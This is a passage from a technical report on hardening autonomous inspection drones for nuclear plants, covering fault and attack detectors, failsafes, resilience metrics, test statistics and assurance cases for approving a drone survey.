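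One detector keeps a running mean $M_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of these changes:

$$M_k = M_{k-1} + \frac{x_k-M_{k-1}}{k}$$

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + (x_k-M_{k-1})(x_k-M_k), \qquad \sigma_k=\sqrt{\frac{S_k}{k-1}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the latest change and $S_k$ is a running total used to calculate the standard deviation. The detector raises an alarm when $x_k$ is more than $n$ standard deviations from the mean, and the developer chooses $n$. Suppose, in ordinary units, that a waypoint coordinate changes by 0 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and $n$ is 4. A flipped sign bit that turns 1.38 metres into −1.38 metres would change the coordinate by 2.76 metres and raise an alarm. A false change of 0.3 metres would go undetected because it is below the 0.4 metre threshold.

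The other detector is an autoencoder, a small neural network trained to reproduce its own input. It compresses 13 changes into 3 numbers and then tries to rebuild all 13. Its reconstruction error is

$$E = \frac{1}{13}\sum_{i=1}^{13}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the rebuilt value. Training on fault-free flights teaches the network which changes normally occur together. If the next waypoint moves to the right while the commanded speed increases to the left, each change may be normal by itself, but the combination will be hard to rebuild. The alarm threshold is the largest error seen in fault-free flights.

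After an alarm, the drone repeats a calculation with fresh data. With the running-mean detector, it repeats whichever stage triggered the alarm, which takes about 289 milliseconds for a map and 83 for a path. With the autoencoder, it repeats only the control stage, which takes 0.46 milliseconds. *Silent Data Corruption in Robot Operating System*, a longer account of the work by Hsiao, Wan and colleagues, reports that the control stage discards the suspicious waypoint and takes the next one.

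The running-mean method increased computing time by up to 2.22% and the autoencoder by up to 0.0062%. However, averages over a whole flight can hide a dangerous delay. A drone flying at 2 metres per second travels 58 centimetres while it rebuilds a map. These timings come from a desktop processor.

The table shows how many flights succeeded with each detector. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show what share of the drop in success rate each detector reversed.

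| Environment | Success, running mean | Success, autoencoder | Loss reversed, running mean | Loss reversed, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 99.3% | 100.0% | 74% | 100% |
| Factory | 98.7% | 99.3% | 84% | 92% |
| Sparse obstacles | 94.3% | 95.0% | 90% | 100% |
| Dense obstacles | 83.0% | 84.7% | 79% | 97% |

The paper's reported recoveries of up to 89.6% and up to 100% of failures are therefore best cases. On the farm, the 100% refers to only about eight failed flights out of 300. Among sparse obstacles, it means the success rate returned to the fault-free 95%, so one flight in 20 still failed. The faults had lowered the success rate by only 6.7 points, and the fault-free rate, measured over 100 flights, is uncertain by about 4 points either way.

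The tests of both detectors injected one random bit flip per simulated flight. Repeating a calculation works in that case because the fault is gone by then. If the weights in memory are corrupted or an adversarial patch is still in view, repeating the calculation will probably give the same wrong answer. An attacker could also move a false value gradually, so that no single change looks unusual.

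The longer paper helps a team decide where to put a monitor. In the factory, an autoencoder that monitored only perception reversed 20% of the worst increase in flight time. Monitoring only control reversed 73%, and monitoring all three stages reversed 87%. A team with room for only one monitor should probably put it on control, because errors from earlier stages pass through there, although a control monitor won't detect a missed crack.

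A drone could instead carry three computers that vote on each result. Hsiao and colleagues (2021) estimated that the extra weight and power would make the same flight take 1.06 times as long on one drone and 1.91 times as long on a small DJI Spark. At the higher figure, a flight planned for four and a half minutes would take about 8.6 minutes, which is longer than an eight-minute battery would last.

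### Cross-checking sensors

A drone can detect some false readings by comparing independent estimates of its movement. Silva (2026), in *A Security-Aware Edge Artificial Intelligence Framework for Robust Autonomous Decision-Making*, does this with an extended Kalman filter that combines satellite, IMU and camera data. The difference between a measurement and the filter's prediction is the residual $r$. The software compares it with the difference it would normally expect:

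$$\varepsilon = r^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} r$$

where $S$ is the expected covariance of the residual. For a single measurement, $\varepsilon$ is the squared number of standard deviations. Silva set the alarm at the value that normal readings should exceed only 1% of the time, which is 6.63 for one measurement. If the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, a residual of 1 metre gives $\varepsilon = 4$ and no alarm, while 1.5 metres gives 9 and an alarm.

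At 20 checks a second, even a well-calibrated check with this threshold would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average. If the software waited for three alarms in a row and the errors were independent, a false alarm would occur about once in 14 hours, and detection would take a tenth of a second longer. In practice, errors tend to last for several readings, so the team should measure the rate on its own flight logs.

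Slow attacks are harder to detect because the filter follows them. Suppose a false position drifts by 0.5 metres per second, the drone receives five fixes a second and the filter corrects 20% of each residual. The residual never exceeds 0.5 metres, so $\varepsilon$ stays at or below 1. Yet after ten seconds the drone's estimated position is wrong by more than 4 metres. To catch this, the software has to compare the estimate with a source that the false signal can't influence, such as landmarks on the building. Indoors, it could compare lidar with the camera and IMU.

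Estimates of uncertainty can trigger a failsafe before two sensors disagree. If a drone loses its position fixes and its accelerometer may be wrong by 0.1 m/s², the position error could reach 0.5 metres after

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5}{0.1}} \approx 3.2 \text{ seconds}$$

A drone that needs half-metre accuracy should therefore stop the inspection after about three seconds without a fix, even if everything still looks normal.

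A vision model's uncertainty is less dependable, because an adversarial patch may make the model confidently wrong. High uncertainty is a good reason to slow down, but the drone should not ignore another alarm just because the model's uncertainty is low.

### Flight tests against simulated attacks

Silva tested the cross-checks outdoors on a 1.8-kilogram quadcopter, with 20 flights of about five minutes for each type of attack. The attacks changed data inside the drone's software and did not use false radio signals or printed patterns.

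| Simulated attack | Detected | False positives | Time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually drifting satellite position | 92% | 4.1% | 180 ms |
| Altered camera pictures | 88% | 5.3% | 210 ms |
| False IMU readings | 90% | 4.7% | 165 ms |

Adding the 0.35 seconds that Parmar and colleagues measured for starting a landing brings the total to 0.52 to 0.56 seconds. That would be fast enough for their worst gyroscope fault, although the two studies used different drones and faults. This monitor would not respond to the roughly one in ten attacks that it failed to detect.

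It is hard to tell from the false-positive figures how often false alarms would interrupt a survey. Neither 92% nor 4.1% is a whole number of flights out of 20, so Silva probably counted shorter periods or several attacks per flight. A plant would need the number of false alarms per flight hour.

When the monitor raises an alarm, a safety filter blocks the navigation command. The filter also blocks commands that would make the drone fly faster than 5 metres per second, turn faster than 120 degrees per second or come within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. The 1.5-metre limit would prevent many close-up inspections. The drone then hovers, or loiters if its position is stable, and returns home if the anomaly lasts more than two seconds. If its GNSS signal is being spoofed, returning home could make matters worse unless the software has stopped using the false position.

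Silva reports that the full system reduced unsafe commands by more than 85%. The paper's results table gives the number of unsafe commands only as high, medium or low, so readers can't check this figure. The table also gives a 42% detection rate for the version with no security mechanisms, which is hard to interpret. The tests provide some evidence that cross-checks can run quickly on a small onboard computer, but little evidence about attackers who know the alarm threshold and stay below it.

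### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance, the approach in ASTM F3269, hands control to a simpler, better-verified controller near a safety limit. The monitor has to switch early enough for the drone to stop, at a distance of at least

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

from an obstacle, where $v$ is speed, $t_r$ the delay before braking, $a$ the deceleration and $m$ the required clearance. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, braking at 4 m/s² and a clearance of 0.4 metres, a drone flying at 2 metres per second must switch 1.3 metres away. At 1 metre per second, the distance falls to about 0.73 metres, so a slower drone can inspect the wall from closer.

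*A Multi-Layer Resilient Architecture for Autonomous Quadcopter Flight Under Environmental Uncertainties* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies this method to a simulated bridge inspection. Separate monitors watch the path planner and the flight controls. The software switches to another planner if the planned path comes too close to an obstacle or the map is more than 100 milliseconds out of date. It switches to another flight controller when the wind exceeds 3 metres per second, the speed at which the main controller began to stray more than 20 centimetres from its path. If no alternative is safe, the drone hovers.

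The researchers ran 100 simulations of each scenario. In strong wind among dense obstacles, the backups cut the drone's average path deviation from 13.0 to 4.4 centimetres, and the drone still covered 95% of the bridge. Its target point lay in free space 99.97% of the time, up from 98.70%.

In the hardest scenario, obstacles made parts of the bridge unreachable. The drone covered 63.5% of the bridge and ended the mission after making no progress for two minutes. Its target point lay in occupied space 0.16% of the time, or about one second in a ten-minute flight. The backups reduced violations of the safety limit but did not eliminate them.

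The simulations tested wind and obstacles but no attacks. If a backup controller receives the same false position as the main one, it can also steer the drone into a wall. To handle attacks, the monitor needs its own source of information, such as a simple distance sensor that can stop the drone regardless of the camera's output. The researchers also chose the wind threshold from simulations, so plant operators would have to confirm it on the real drone.

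### Choosing between hover, return, landing and manual control

The right failsafe depends on which parts of the drone still work and what lies below it.

| Response | What must still work | Main risks inside a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Attitude control and a position estimate | The battery runs down, or a false position makes the drone drift into equipment |
| Return | A position estimate, a clear route and enough battery | The drone hits something on the way or spreads contamination |
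| Land | Attitude control and an estimate of height | The drone lands on equipment, in water or where nobody can retrieve it |
| Manual control | Video and command links, and a trained pilot | Walls block the radio, or the pilot reacts too late |

After a gyroscope fault, a drone may be unable to hover or return, so landing immediately is probably best unless it has a spare gyroscope. A drone that loses only its radio link still has a reliable position estimate and can return. Manual control suits a drone whose automatic navigation has failed but whose video is still clear, unless someone may be interfering with the command link.

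Landing in a contaminated room can save the equipment but lose the drone, because workers may have to leave it there to avoid too much radiation exposure. In the worked dose budget, the drone could absorb 50 grays, a limit it would reach in just over six hours lying in a field of 8 grays per hour. Even if a robot recovered the drone the next day, the plant would have to replace its electronics.

The operator can reduce these losses by choosing landing sites along the route before the flight. Each part of the route can have its own failsafe, such as turning back in a corridor or landing on a clear platform deeper inside. Engineers should rehearse each failsafe in a simulator and check that a power disturbance in the flight controller can't leave it set to do nothing.

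Hovering also needs a time limit. If a drone has four minutes of battery left, needs two to leave the room and must keep one in reserve, it can hover for only one minute. The table gives example limits for a drone surveying a room.

| Step | Time limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a gyroscope fault and choose a response | 0.56 s | The lead time is 0.91 s and starting a landing takes 0.35 s |
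| Continue without a position fix | 3 s | The error could reach half a metre |
| Hover after losing the radio link | 1 minute | The battery must cover the return |
| Resume the survey | After 10 s of consistent readings | A false drift of 0.5 metres per second would become obvious |

A drone could switch repeatedly between the survey and the failsafe if it resumes before its readings have been consistent for a minimum period. After a suspected attack, a person should decide whether to resume, because the attacker may only have paused.

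### When the drone is safe but its findings are not

A drone can fall back safely and still leave engineers with unreliable data. The inspection record should distinguish "not inspected" from "no defect found". After an alarm, the software should mark the affected pictures as invalid. For a slow position error, these include every picture taken since two independent position sources last agreed, because the error may have started long before the alarm.

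Motion blur gives a simple check on the pictures. The bridge preprint calculates the rotation speed at which the image moves by one pixel during an exposure:

$$\omega = \frac{d}{f\,t}$$

where $d$ is the width of a pixel on the sensor, $f$ the focal length and $t$ the exposure time. For its camera, with an exposure of 1 millisecond in bright light, the limit is about 89 degrees per second. The simulated drone turned at 27 to 32 degrees per second on average in most scenarios, well below that. In a dark room that required 10 milliseconds, the limit would fall to about 9 degrees per second, and the same movement would blur details by three pixels or more. A fine crack could disappear.

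Engineers should also compare the area covered with the area planned. If a drone photographs 95% of a wall and the model has a recall of 0.95, the inspection finds about 90% of evenly spread cracks. With 5 cracks on the wall, the expected number of misses is 0.49, compared with 0.25 with full coverage.

The response depends on what went wrong. If the pictures are blurred, the drone can fly again more slowly to replace them. If someone has corrupted the model but the stored pictures are sound, engineers can run a verified copy of the model on them without another flight. If the camera is worn, the plant needs a different one. If a suspicious mark appears beside a crack, an engineer should examine the picture. If the picture is inconclusive, the plant can send another type of sensor before asking a worker to enter a radiation area.

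Some areas will remain uninspected. The person responsible for the wall has to know which ones and set a deadline for inspecting them, especially if the plant relies on the survey for a required examination.

### Spare drones and ground sensors

After a severe accident, a nuclear plant may need measurements even if it loses several drones. In *Severe NPP Accident Management by Integrated Drone-Based Monitoring System*, Kharchenko, Roth and colleagues propose keeping the fleet far from the plant, so that the accident is less likely to destroy the drones. Some drones would relay radio signals, while others would carry cameras or drop sensors. If the lead relay drone failed, another would take over. The plant's wired sensors would remain in use, with backup batteries in the measuring units. The paper describes a concept and reports no flight tests.

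Sun, Fesenko and colleagues (2022), in *UAV and IoT-Based Systems for the Monitoring of Industrial Facilities*, calculate how much such a fleet would add to a plant's existing control rooms. Their model includes the main control room, an emergency control room, a flying control centre supported by drones, and a private cloud service. The probability that the whole system works is

$$P = P_s\left[1-\prod_i(1-P_i)\right]\left[1-\prod_j(1-D_j)\right]$$

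where $P_s$ is the probability that the sensors work, $P_i$ that channel $i$ delivers its data and $D_j$ that decision system $j$ works. The system needs its sensors, at least one channel and at least one decision system.

In one emergency scenario, the control rooms' communication links fail at nine times their normal rate. After 15 hours without repairs, the two control rooms have an 88.3% chance of still providing monitoring. Adding the drone channel raises this to 89.1%, and adding the cloud as well raises it to 90.7%. The gain from the drones is small because their links are fragile in the model. The published results imply a 93% chance that the drone channel has failed by the 15-hour mark.

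If the drones and cloud can monitor only part of the site, these results mean an 88.3% chance of full monitoring and a 2.4% chance of partial monitoring. Emergency crews might still learn from partial data which areas to avoid. The numbers need checking before a plant uses them, because the paper states a basic failure rate of about 0.001 per hour but its results fit a rate of 0.01. At the stated rate, the two control rooms alone would have a reliability of about 0.998.

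### When one flaw stops every drone

Multiplying probabilities in this way assumes that the channels fail independently. Suppose a mission needs at least three of five drones to succeed, and each has a 0.90 chance. If their failures are independent, the chance of success is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.9^{\,i}\,0.1^{\,5-i} \approx 0.991$$

If there is also a 5% chance that one shared flaw stops all five drones, the chance of success falls to $0.95 \times 0.991 \approx 0.942$. The chance of failure rises almost sevenfold, from 0.9% to 5.8%, even though each drone performs as before when the flaw is absent.

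Adding more drones helps little against a common-cause failure. A sixth drone would raise the chance of success from 0.942 to 0.949, and adding more could never raise it above 0.95. Halving the chance of the shared flaw would raise the chance of success to 0.967 with the original five drones.

Drones in the same fleet can share flaws such as a poisoned model, a stolen signing key or a batch of weak components. In the bridge preprint's tests, three drones that divided the work covered 76.5% of the partly blocked bridge, compared with 63.5% for one drone. All three ran the same software, so an error in it could have affected the whole survey. Each drone had its own part of the bridge, so using three did not automatically provide a backup.

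Kharchenko and colleagues recommend using different kinds of sensors and communication links for this reason. A plant could keep one drone that navigates by lidar alongside others that use cameras, and compare the drones' radiation readings with those from fixed monitors. It could also update one drone at a time and test it before updating the rest. This would give the team more systems to test and maintain, but if it found a poisoned model, it could ground the affected drones and finish the survey with one that used a different model.

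## Measuring resilience and judging whether the evidence suffices

Testing and hardening a drone produces recall figures from patch tests, results from bit-flip campaigns, detection times and records of failsafe rehearsals. Someone then has to decide whether this evidence justifies relying on the drone. No current rule sets a pass mark for perception, so the plant's operator has to choose its own measures and state in advance what result would be good enough.

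### The resilience index

The index that researchers used to compare hardened networks also works for a flight. It divides the performance delivered over a time window by undisturbed performance over the same window:

$$R = \frac{\int_0^T P(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T P_0(t)\,dt}$$

Here $P(t)$ is performance at time $t$, $P_0$ is undisturbed performance and $T$ is the length of the time window. If there are several disturbances, Moskalenko and colleagues (2023) average the ratio over them. The networks' indices covered training steps instead of seconds, so plant operators can't compare them with an index measured in flight.

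Suppose glare cuts a detector's mAP from 0.80 to 0.40 for 60 seconds. The detector then partly recovers and stays at 0.72 for the other 240 seconds of the window:

$$R = \frac{0.40 \times 60 + 0.72 \times 240}{0.80 \times 300} = \frac{196.8}{240} = 0.82$$

The table shows two other disturbances with the same index. "Recovered" means back to 95% of the original performance, which here is an mAP of 0.76. Moskalenko and colleagues use this 95% criterion for successful adaptation.

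| mAP during the 300 seconds | Index | Lowest mAP | Time until recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 for 60 s, then 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.40 | Not within the window |
| 0.656 throughout | 0.82 | 0.656 | Not within the window |
| 0 for 54 s, then 0.80 | 0.82 | 0 | 54 s |

For a drone that steers by its camera, the 54-second blackout is by far the worst. A constant acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² would put its position estimate off by about 146 metres by the end. For a crack survey, the blackout may be the easiest to deal with, because a long run of empty results stands out and the drone can fly that stretch again. A detector that stays at 0.656 leaves no such gap for engineers to notice.

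*6G Resilience* (2025), a white paper on mobile networks, uses the rate of recovery to distinguish disturbances with the same index. *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026) points out that the lowest point alone doesn't show how long the loss lasted or how much it added up to. A plant should therefore report the depth and duration of the loss and the recovery time alongside the index.

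The index also depends on the time window over which it is calculated. The same glare gives 0.955 over a 20-minute flight if the detector is undisturbed for the rest of it. The plant should fix the window before the test so that a supplier can't improve the result by flying for longer.

Other measures depend on where an analyst marks the end of the drop and the start of the recovery. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, trained software to mark these stages, using simulated failures of wireless networks. On average, the best models' resilience measures were off by less than 1% on those networks, but by 1.65 to 9.56% on a simulated airport that was not in the training data. If an index of 0.82 were off by 9.56%, the true value could be about 0.74 or 0.90. Drone teams would need to check such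 software on their own flights before relying on it for scores near a pass mark.

Bit flips and attacks of the same size can have very different effects, so Moskalenko and colleagues suggest repeating each experiment many times and reporting the median and interquartile range. The worst results also matter for approval, because the median can be 0.95 even if one run in ten falls to 0.30.

### Choosing a measure that fits the mission

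mAP is convenient, but the plant's losses come from missed defects, wrong locations, collisions and drones that it can't retrieve. Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Resilience and Robustness of Autonomous Systems*, argue that a component's average time between failures doesn't show how a fault spreads through a drone. They measure flight time, energy and the share of flights that succeed.

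In one set of simulations, a drone had to reach a goal without hitting anything while its depth camera gave noisy distances. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre reduced the success rate only from 100% to 95%, but flights took 25% longer. At 2 metres, the success rate was 82% and energy use more than doubled. A drone with little battery in reserve might not finish such a flight, so plant operators who counted only collisions would underestimate the effect of the noise. These results concern simulated navigation and don't show how many defects a noisy camera would miss.

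The same researchers use "resilience" for tolerance of random errors and "robustness" for tolerance of malicious ones. A supplier who calls a drone resilient in this sense is claiming that it tolerates random errors, not that it withstands attacks.

For an inspection, the plant can count the defects that the drone both finds and records in the right place. If recall is 0.95 and a half-metre position error puts one crack in four in the wrong panel, the survey reports 71% of the cracks correctly. The position error would not change mAP, which is calculated by comparing boxes within a picture and does not depend on where on the building the picture was taken.

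The resilience index also gives every second the same weight, although cracks tend to cluster. Suppose recall halves from 0.95 to 0.475 for a fifth of the survey and is normal otherwise. On a wall with five cracks, the drone misses 0.725 on average if one crack is in the affected stretch and about 1.7 if three are, but the index is the same in both cases.

### What a number of clean trials can prove

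The calculation for test cracks also applies to failures. If a drone completes 299 independent trials without a failure, the plant's operators can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1% ($0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$). They can't claim that it never fails, because a drone with a true failure rate of 0.5% would still complete 299 trials without a failure 22% of the time.

One failure does not end the test if the plan allowed for it, but the plan then needs more trials from the start.

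| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

A team that plans 299 trials, sees a failure and then extends the test to 473 has given itself two chances to pass, so its confidence is lower than 95%. Trials run before a software repair don't count as evidence for the repaired version.

Repeated submissions weaken a test in a similar way. Suppose a model must find all 29 test cracks to pass, and a supplier submits 20 versions, each with a recall of 0.90. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. The plant should limit the number of attempts and keep the test cracks secret, because a developer who sees which ones the model missed can tune the next version to them.

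Independence is hard to achieve with drones. Flights on the same afternoon share light, dust and calibration. If the 299 trials came from 13 sessions of 23 and results within a session had a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the sample by

$$1 + (23-1)\times 0.1 = 3.2$$

This leaves about 93 effective trials, only enough to show that the failure rate is below about 3.2%. Adding sessions would help more than adding flights to each session.

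Moskalenko and colleagues (2023) describe a test plan for the index itself. The plant chooses a minimum index, an acceptable probability of falling below it, a tolerance $\eta$ for estimating that probability and an error risk $\delta$. The number of tests is

$$N = \frac{12}{\eta^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 5% risk of error, $N$ is about 14,400. Tightening the tolerance to 1 point raises $N$ to about 360,000. The method needs far more tests than a zero-failure plan because it estimates the probability even when some tests fail. Moskalenko and colleagues also describe a way to stop testing early when the result is clearly good or bad.

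All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. Bulusu warns that systems can pass laboratory tests and then fail in the field, when calibration drift, delays and unfamiliar operating conditions occur together. Hundreds of flights without a failure in a bright hall therefore provide little evidence of how the system will perform in a dusty room.

### An attacker who searches for the failing case

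A failure rate measures how often a system fails under randomly selected conditions, so even a correct rate doesn't show how often the system will fail when an attacker selects them deliberately. Suppose the crack detector fails on one scene in a million. A test with 299 random scenes would have only a 0.03% chance of including one of these scenes. An attacker who tries three million scenes on a copy of the model would have a 95% chance of finding one, and could then use that scene in every attack.

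A red team searches as an attacker would, so it can find failures that random trials almost certainly miss. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. An unsuccessful search shows only that the team found nothing with the time and access it had, which means little if it had two days and no access to the model's weights. The plant should therefore record the team's hours, the number of queries it made, the access it had and the defences it knew about.

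If a supplier keeps the weights secret, testers can use searches that need only the model's inputs and outputs. Moskalenko and colleagues also recommend these searches for comparing different kinds of model. A plant that can obtain the weights should still give them to the red team.

Formal verification replaces the search with a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the answer. Some methods turn the network into mathematical constraints for a solver, while others calculate guaranteed limits layer by layer. The simplest limit uses the network's maximum sensitivity. In the earlier example of a picture with 1,228,800 values, changing one value across its full range moved the score by 0.0001. If no value can ever move it by more, a change of at most $\varepsilon$ in every value can lower the score by no more than

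$$1{,}228{,}800 \times 0.0001 \times \varepsilon \approx 123\,\varepsilon$$

A crack with a score of 0.9 is then certain to stay above a threshold of 0.5 if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.33%. One brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit picture is 0.39%, so this proof would not cover even the smallest possible change. More careful methods give better limits but need a lot of computing. If a proof fails, an attack may or may not exist.

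A proof that a network withstands small changes to every pixel doesn't cover an attack that uses a printed patch. In 2023 Moskalenko and colleagues found that almost all verification work on neural networks concerned robustness, and that nobody had verified how fast a network recovers. Formal verification is probably more useful for the drone's simpler parts, such as the monitor that enforces the drone's clearance from a wall.

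### An assurance case for replacing a visual check

An assurance case connects test results to a decision. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) lists the notation's six main elements as goals (the claims), strategies for dividing a claim into smaller ones, solutions (the evidence), context, assumptions and justifications. Denney and Pai's *Argument-Based Airworthiness Assurance of Small UAS* uses such an argument to combine a small drone's airworthiness with restrictions on where and how it flies, so evidence that the drone will fly only in an empty room can support the safety case alongside evidence that its motor is reliable.

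For the hypothetical crack-survey drone in a high-radiation room, the plant claims that the drone's survey may replace an examiner's visual check of the concrete walls for one inspection interval. The context is the approved model, camera and route, and a list of the cracks that matter. The argument divides the claim according to the ways the survey could fail.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest counter-argument |
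|---|---|---|---|
| The drone photographs every part of the walls in enough detail | A coverage map, and small print read from pictures taken in flight | The drawings show all the walls | The missing 5% is behind pipes, where leaks make cracks more likely |
| The survey finds at least 98% of the cracks that matter | 149 independent test cracks, all found | The test cracks resemble the real ones | An examiner also notices damp, rust and loose concrete, which the model ignores |
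| The survey records each crack in the right panel | Measured markers on the walls, and replays with false positions | Nobody has moved the markers | A constant error shifts every crack equally, so successive surveys agree and are all wrong |
| No fault or attack removes findings unnoticed | Patch, trigger and bit-flip tests, red-team records and model hashes | No single person can alter both the pictures and their backup | The testers covered only the attacks they thought of |
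| A failed flight leaves workers no worse off | Failsafe rehearsals and flight records | The room is empty during the flight | Workers may have to fetch the drone and then inspect the walls anyway |

Some of these counter-arguments have good answers. If fetching a crashed drone exposes a worker to as much radiation as a visual check, a crash leads to two exposures instead of one. With one crash in 100 flights, the drone still reduces the average exposure by 98%. The plant can answer the objection about pipes by narrowing the claim to the panels the drone covered and inspecting the others in another way. Independently measuring a few markers on each survey would reveal a constant position error.

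The objection about damp and loose concrete is harder to answer, because a crack test can't measure it. The plant could have an engineer look at every picture, which would also catch some missed cracks. It could also run both methods side by side before replacing either. Suppose that across several buildings the examiner finds 54 cracks and the drone 56, with 50 in common. The four cracks that only the examiner found are the ones the plant would lose, and their causes deserve more attention than the totals. If the two methods miss cracks independently, the estimated total is

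$$\frac{54 \times 56}{50} \approx 60.5$$

Together they found 60, so they would have missed about half a crack. If both tend to miss hairline cracks in dark corners, the true number is higher.

Nobody can fully answer the objection about unknown attacks, but the plant can limit how long an undetected attack could affect its results. It can keep the original pictures, reanalyze them when a better model becomes available, and send in an examiner for every fourth survey. The claim therefore covers a single interval rather than the life of the plant.

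The whole claim holds only if all five sub-claims hold. If confidence in each is 95% and the doubts are independent, confidence in the whole claim is only about 77%. These percentages are judgements, but they show why strengthening a weak sub-claim is more useful than running another hundred trials of a strong one.

Whoever writes the case also tends to look for evidence that supports it. Published cases usually take the developer's view, and few contain enough detail to learn from. Wassyng, of the McMaster Centre for Software Certification, presents part of a case for a reactor's automatic shutdown function from the assessor's viewpoint, based on NRC regulation. A plant can apply the same idea by asking someone inclined to refuse approval to write the counter-arguments.

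An external checklist can reveal missing sub-claims. Delseny and colleagues name seven challenges in certifying machine learning: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality, explainability, robustness and verifiability. They deliberately exclude cyber security and consider only models that finish learning before entering service. A supplier could therefore address all seven and still have no argument about a stolen signing key or a model that adapts in flight.

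### Security cases for missions with several drones

*Assurance Case Based Licensing for Nuclear Power Plant Post-Accident Monitoring System* (Sklyar and Kharchenko, 2019) proposes using an assurance case to license drones that monitor a nuclear plant after an accident. *Structured Argumentation for Assurance Case of Monitoring System based on UAVs* (Sklyar and Kharchenko, 2020) adds a procedure for building the argument, text templates, and a standard structure for the argument's diagram. Neither paper describes a licence that a regulator has granted.

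Kharchenko and colleagues (2021) propose adapting an existing method, the advanced security assurance case, for attacks on missions with several drones. In *Advanced Security Assurance Case Based on ISO/IEC 15408*, Potii, Illiashenko and Komin (2015) based the method on the international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. In *Gap-analysis of assurance case-based cybersecurity assessment*, Illiashenko, Kharchenko and Kor (2018) break safety and security requirements into smaller ones and look for gaps in the assessment.

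For a drone fleet, a team might split the requirement "each drone obeys only the plant's commands" into separate requirements for the radio link, the USB port, the stored keys and the spare ground station. If the team has tested signatures on the radio link but not on the USB port, the gap is easy to see. The method would reveal missing evidence only for the listed requirements, so the team could still overlook a requirement that nobody wrote down.

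A fleet also needs a sub-claim about containment. CONCORDIA's *Cyber-attack impacts on multi-UAV missions*, from an EU cyber security project, points out that attacks, unlike ordinary failures, can spread from one drone to another. The project modelled how the performance of fire-survey missions changes over time during an attack, to help planners decide whether to continue. Suppose an attack disables one of five drones immediately and another at the start of each following minute. The fleet's resilience index over five minutes is 0.40, or 0.80 if the plant isolates the first affected drone at once. The evidence for containment should therefore include a timed exercise in which staff isolate one drone while the others are flying.

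### Reasons to withhold approval

The person who approves the drone should not have built it or sold it. A plant should withhold approval if any of the following is true:

- The team chose the pass mark, the time window or the definition of a failure after seeing the results.
- The team tested a different model file, camera or computer from the one that will fly.
- The trials left out the darkest, dustiest or most distant views on the planned route.
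- Nobody who knew the defences tried to defeat them.
- The evidence for a sub-claim is only the supplier's word.
- The inspection record shows uninspected areas as free of defects.
- A hazard that could leave a crack unreported has no matching sub-claim.
- A serious counter-argument has no answer, and no named person has accepted the remaining risk.
- The plant would have no other way to inspect the walls if it had to ground the drone.

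### Events that reopen the case

Approval applies to the system that the team tested, so even a small change can matter. Bulusu describes how a different payload changes a drone's inertia, so that a flight controller tuned for the old weight can make the drone unstable. A heavier camera can therefore require new flight tests as well as new test images of cracks. Calibration drift is harder to notice because nobody has to change anything for it to happen, so the case for approval needs an expiry date as well as a list of events that require retesting.

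The approval document should name the person who watches for each event and can suspend flights.

| Event | What it puts in doubt | Work before the drone's findings count again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, including a compressed one | Detection, and resistance to faults and attacks | Repeat the crack trials, optimise new attacks against the new version and repeat the bit-flip tests |
| New camera or lens | Detail, detection, location and flight | Recalibrate, photograph the test card in flight and repeat the crack trials, with new flight tests if the weight changed |
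| New site or room | Every sub-claim | Test on local concrete and lighting, and choose new landing sites |
| Accumulated dose reaches the limit set for a part | Picture quality and flight reliability | Replace the part, then repeat the tests for a new camera or computer |
| Published attack or software vulnerability | Resistance to attacks | Find out within a fixed time whether it applies, and suspend reliance on the findings if it does |
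| A person finds a crack that the drone missed | Detection, and every survey since the last good check | Find the cause and rerun the stored pictures |
| The approval expires | Calibration and all the assumptions | Repeat a sample of each test and compare it with the original results |
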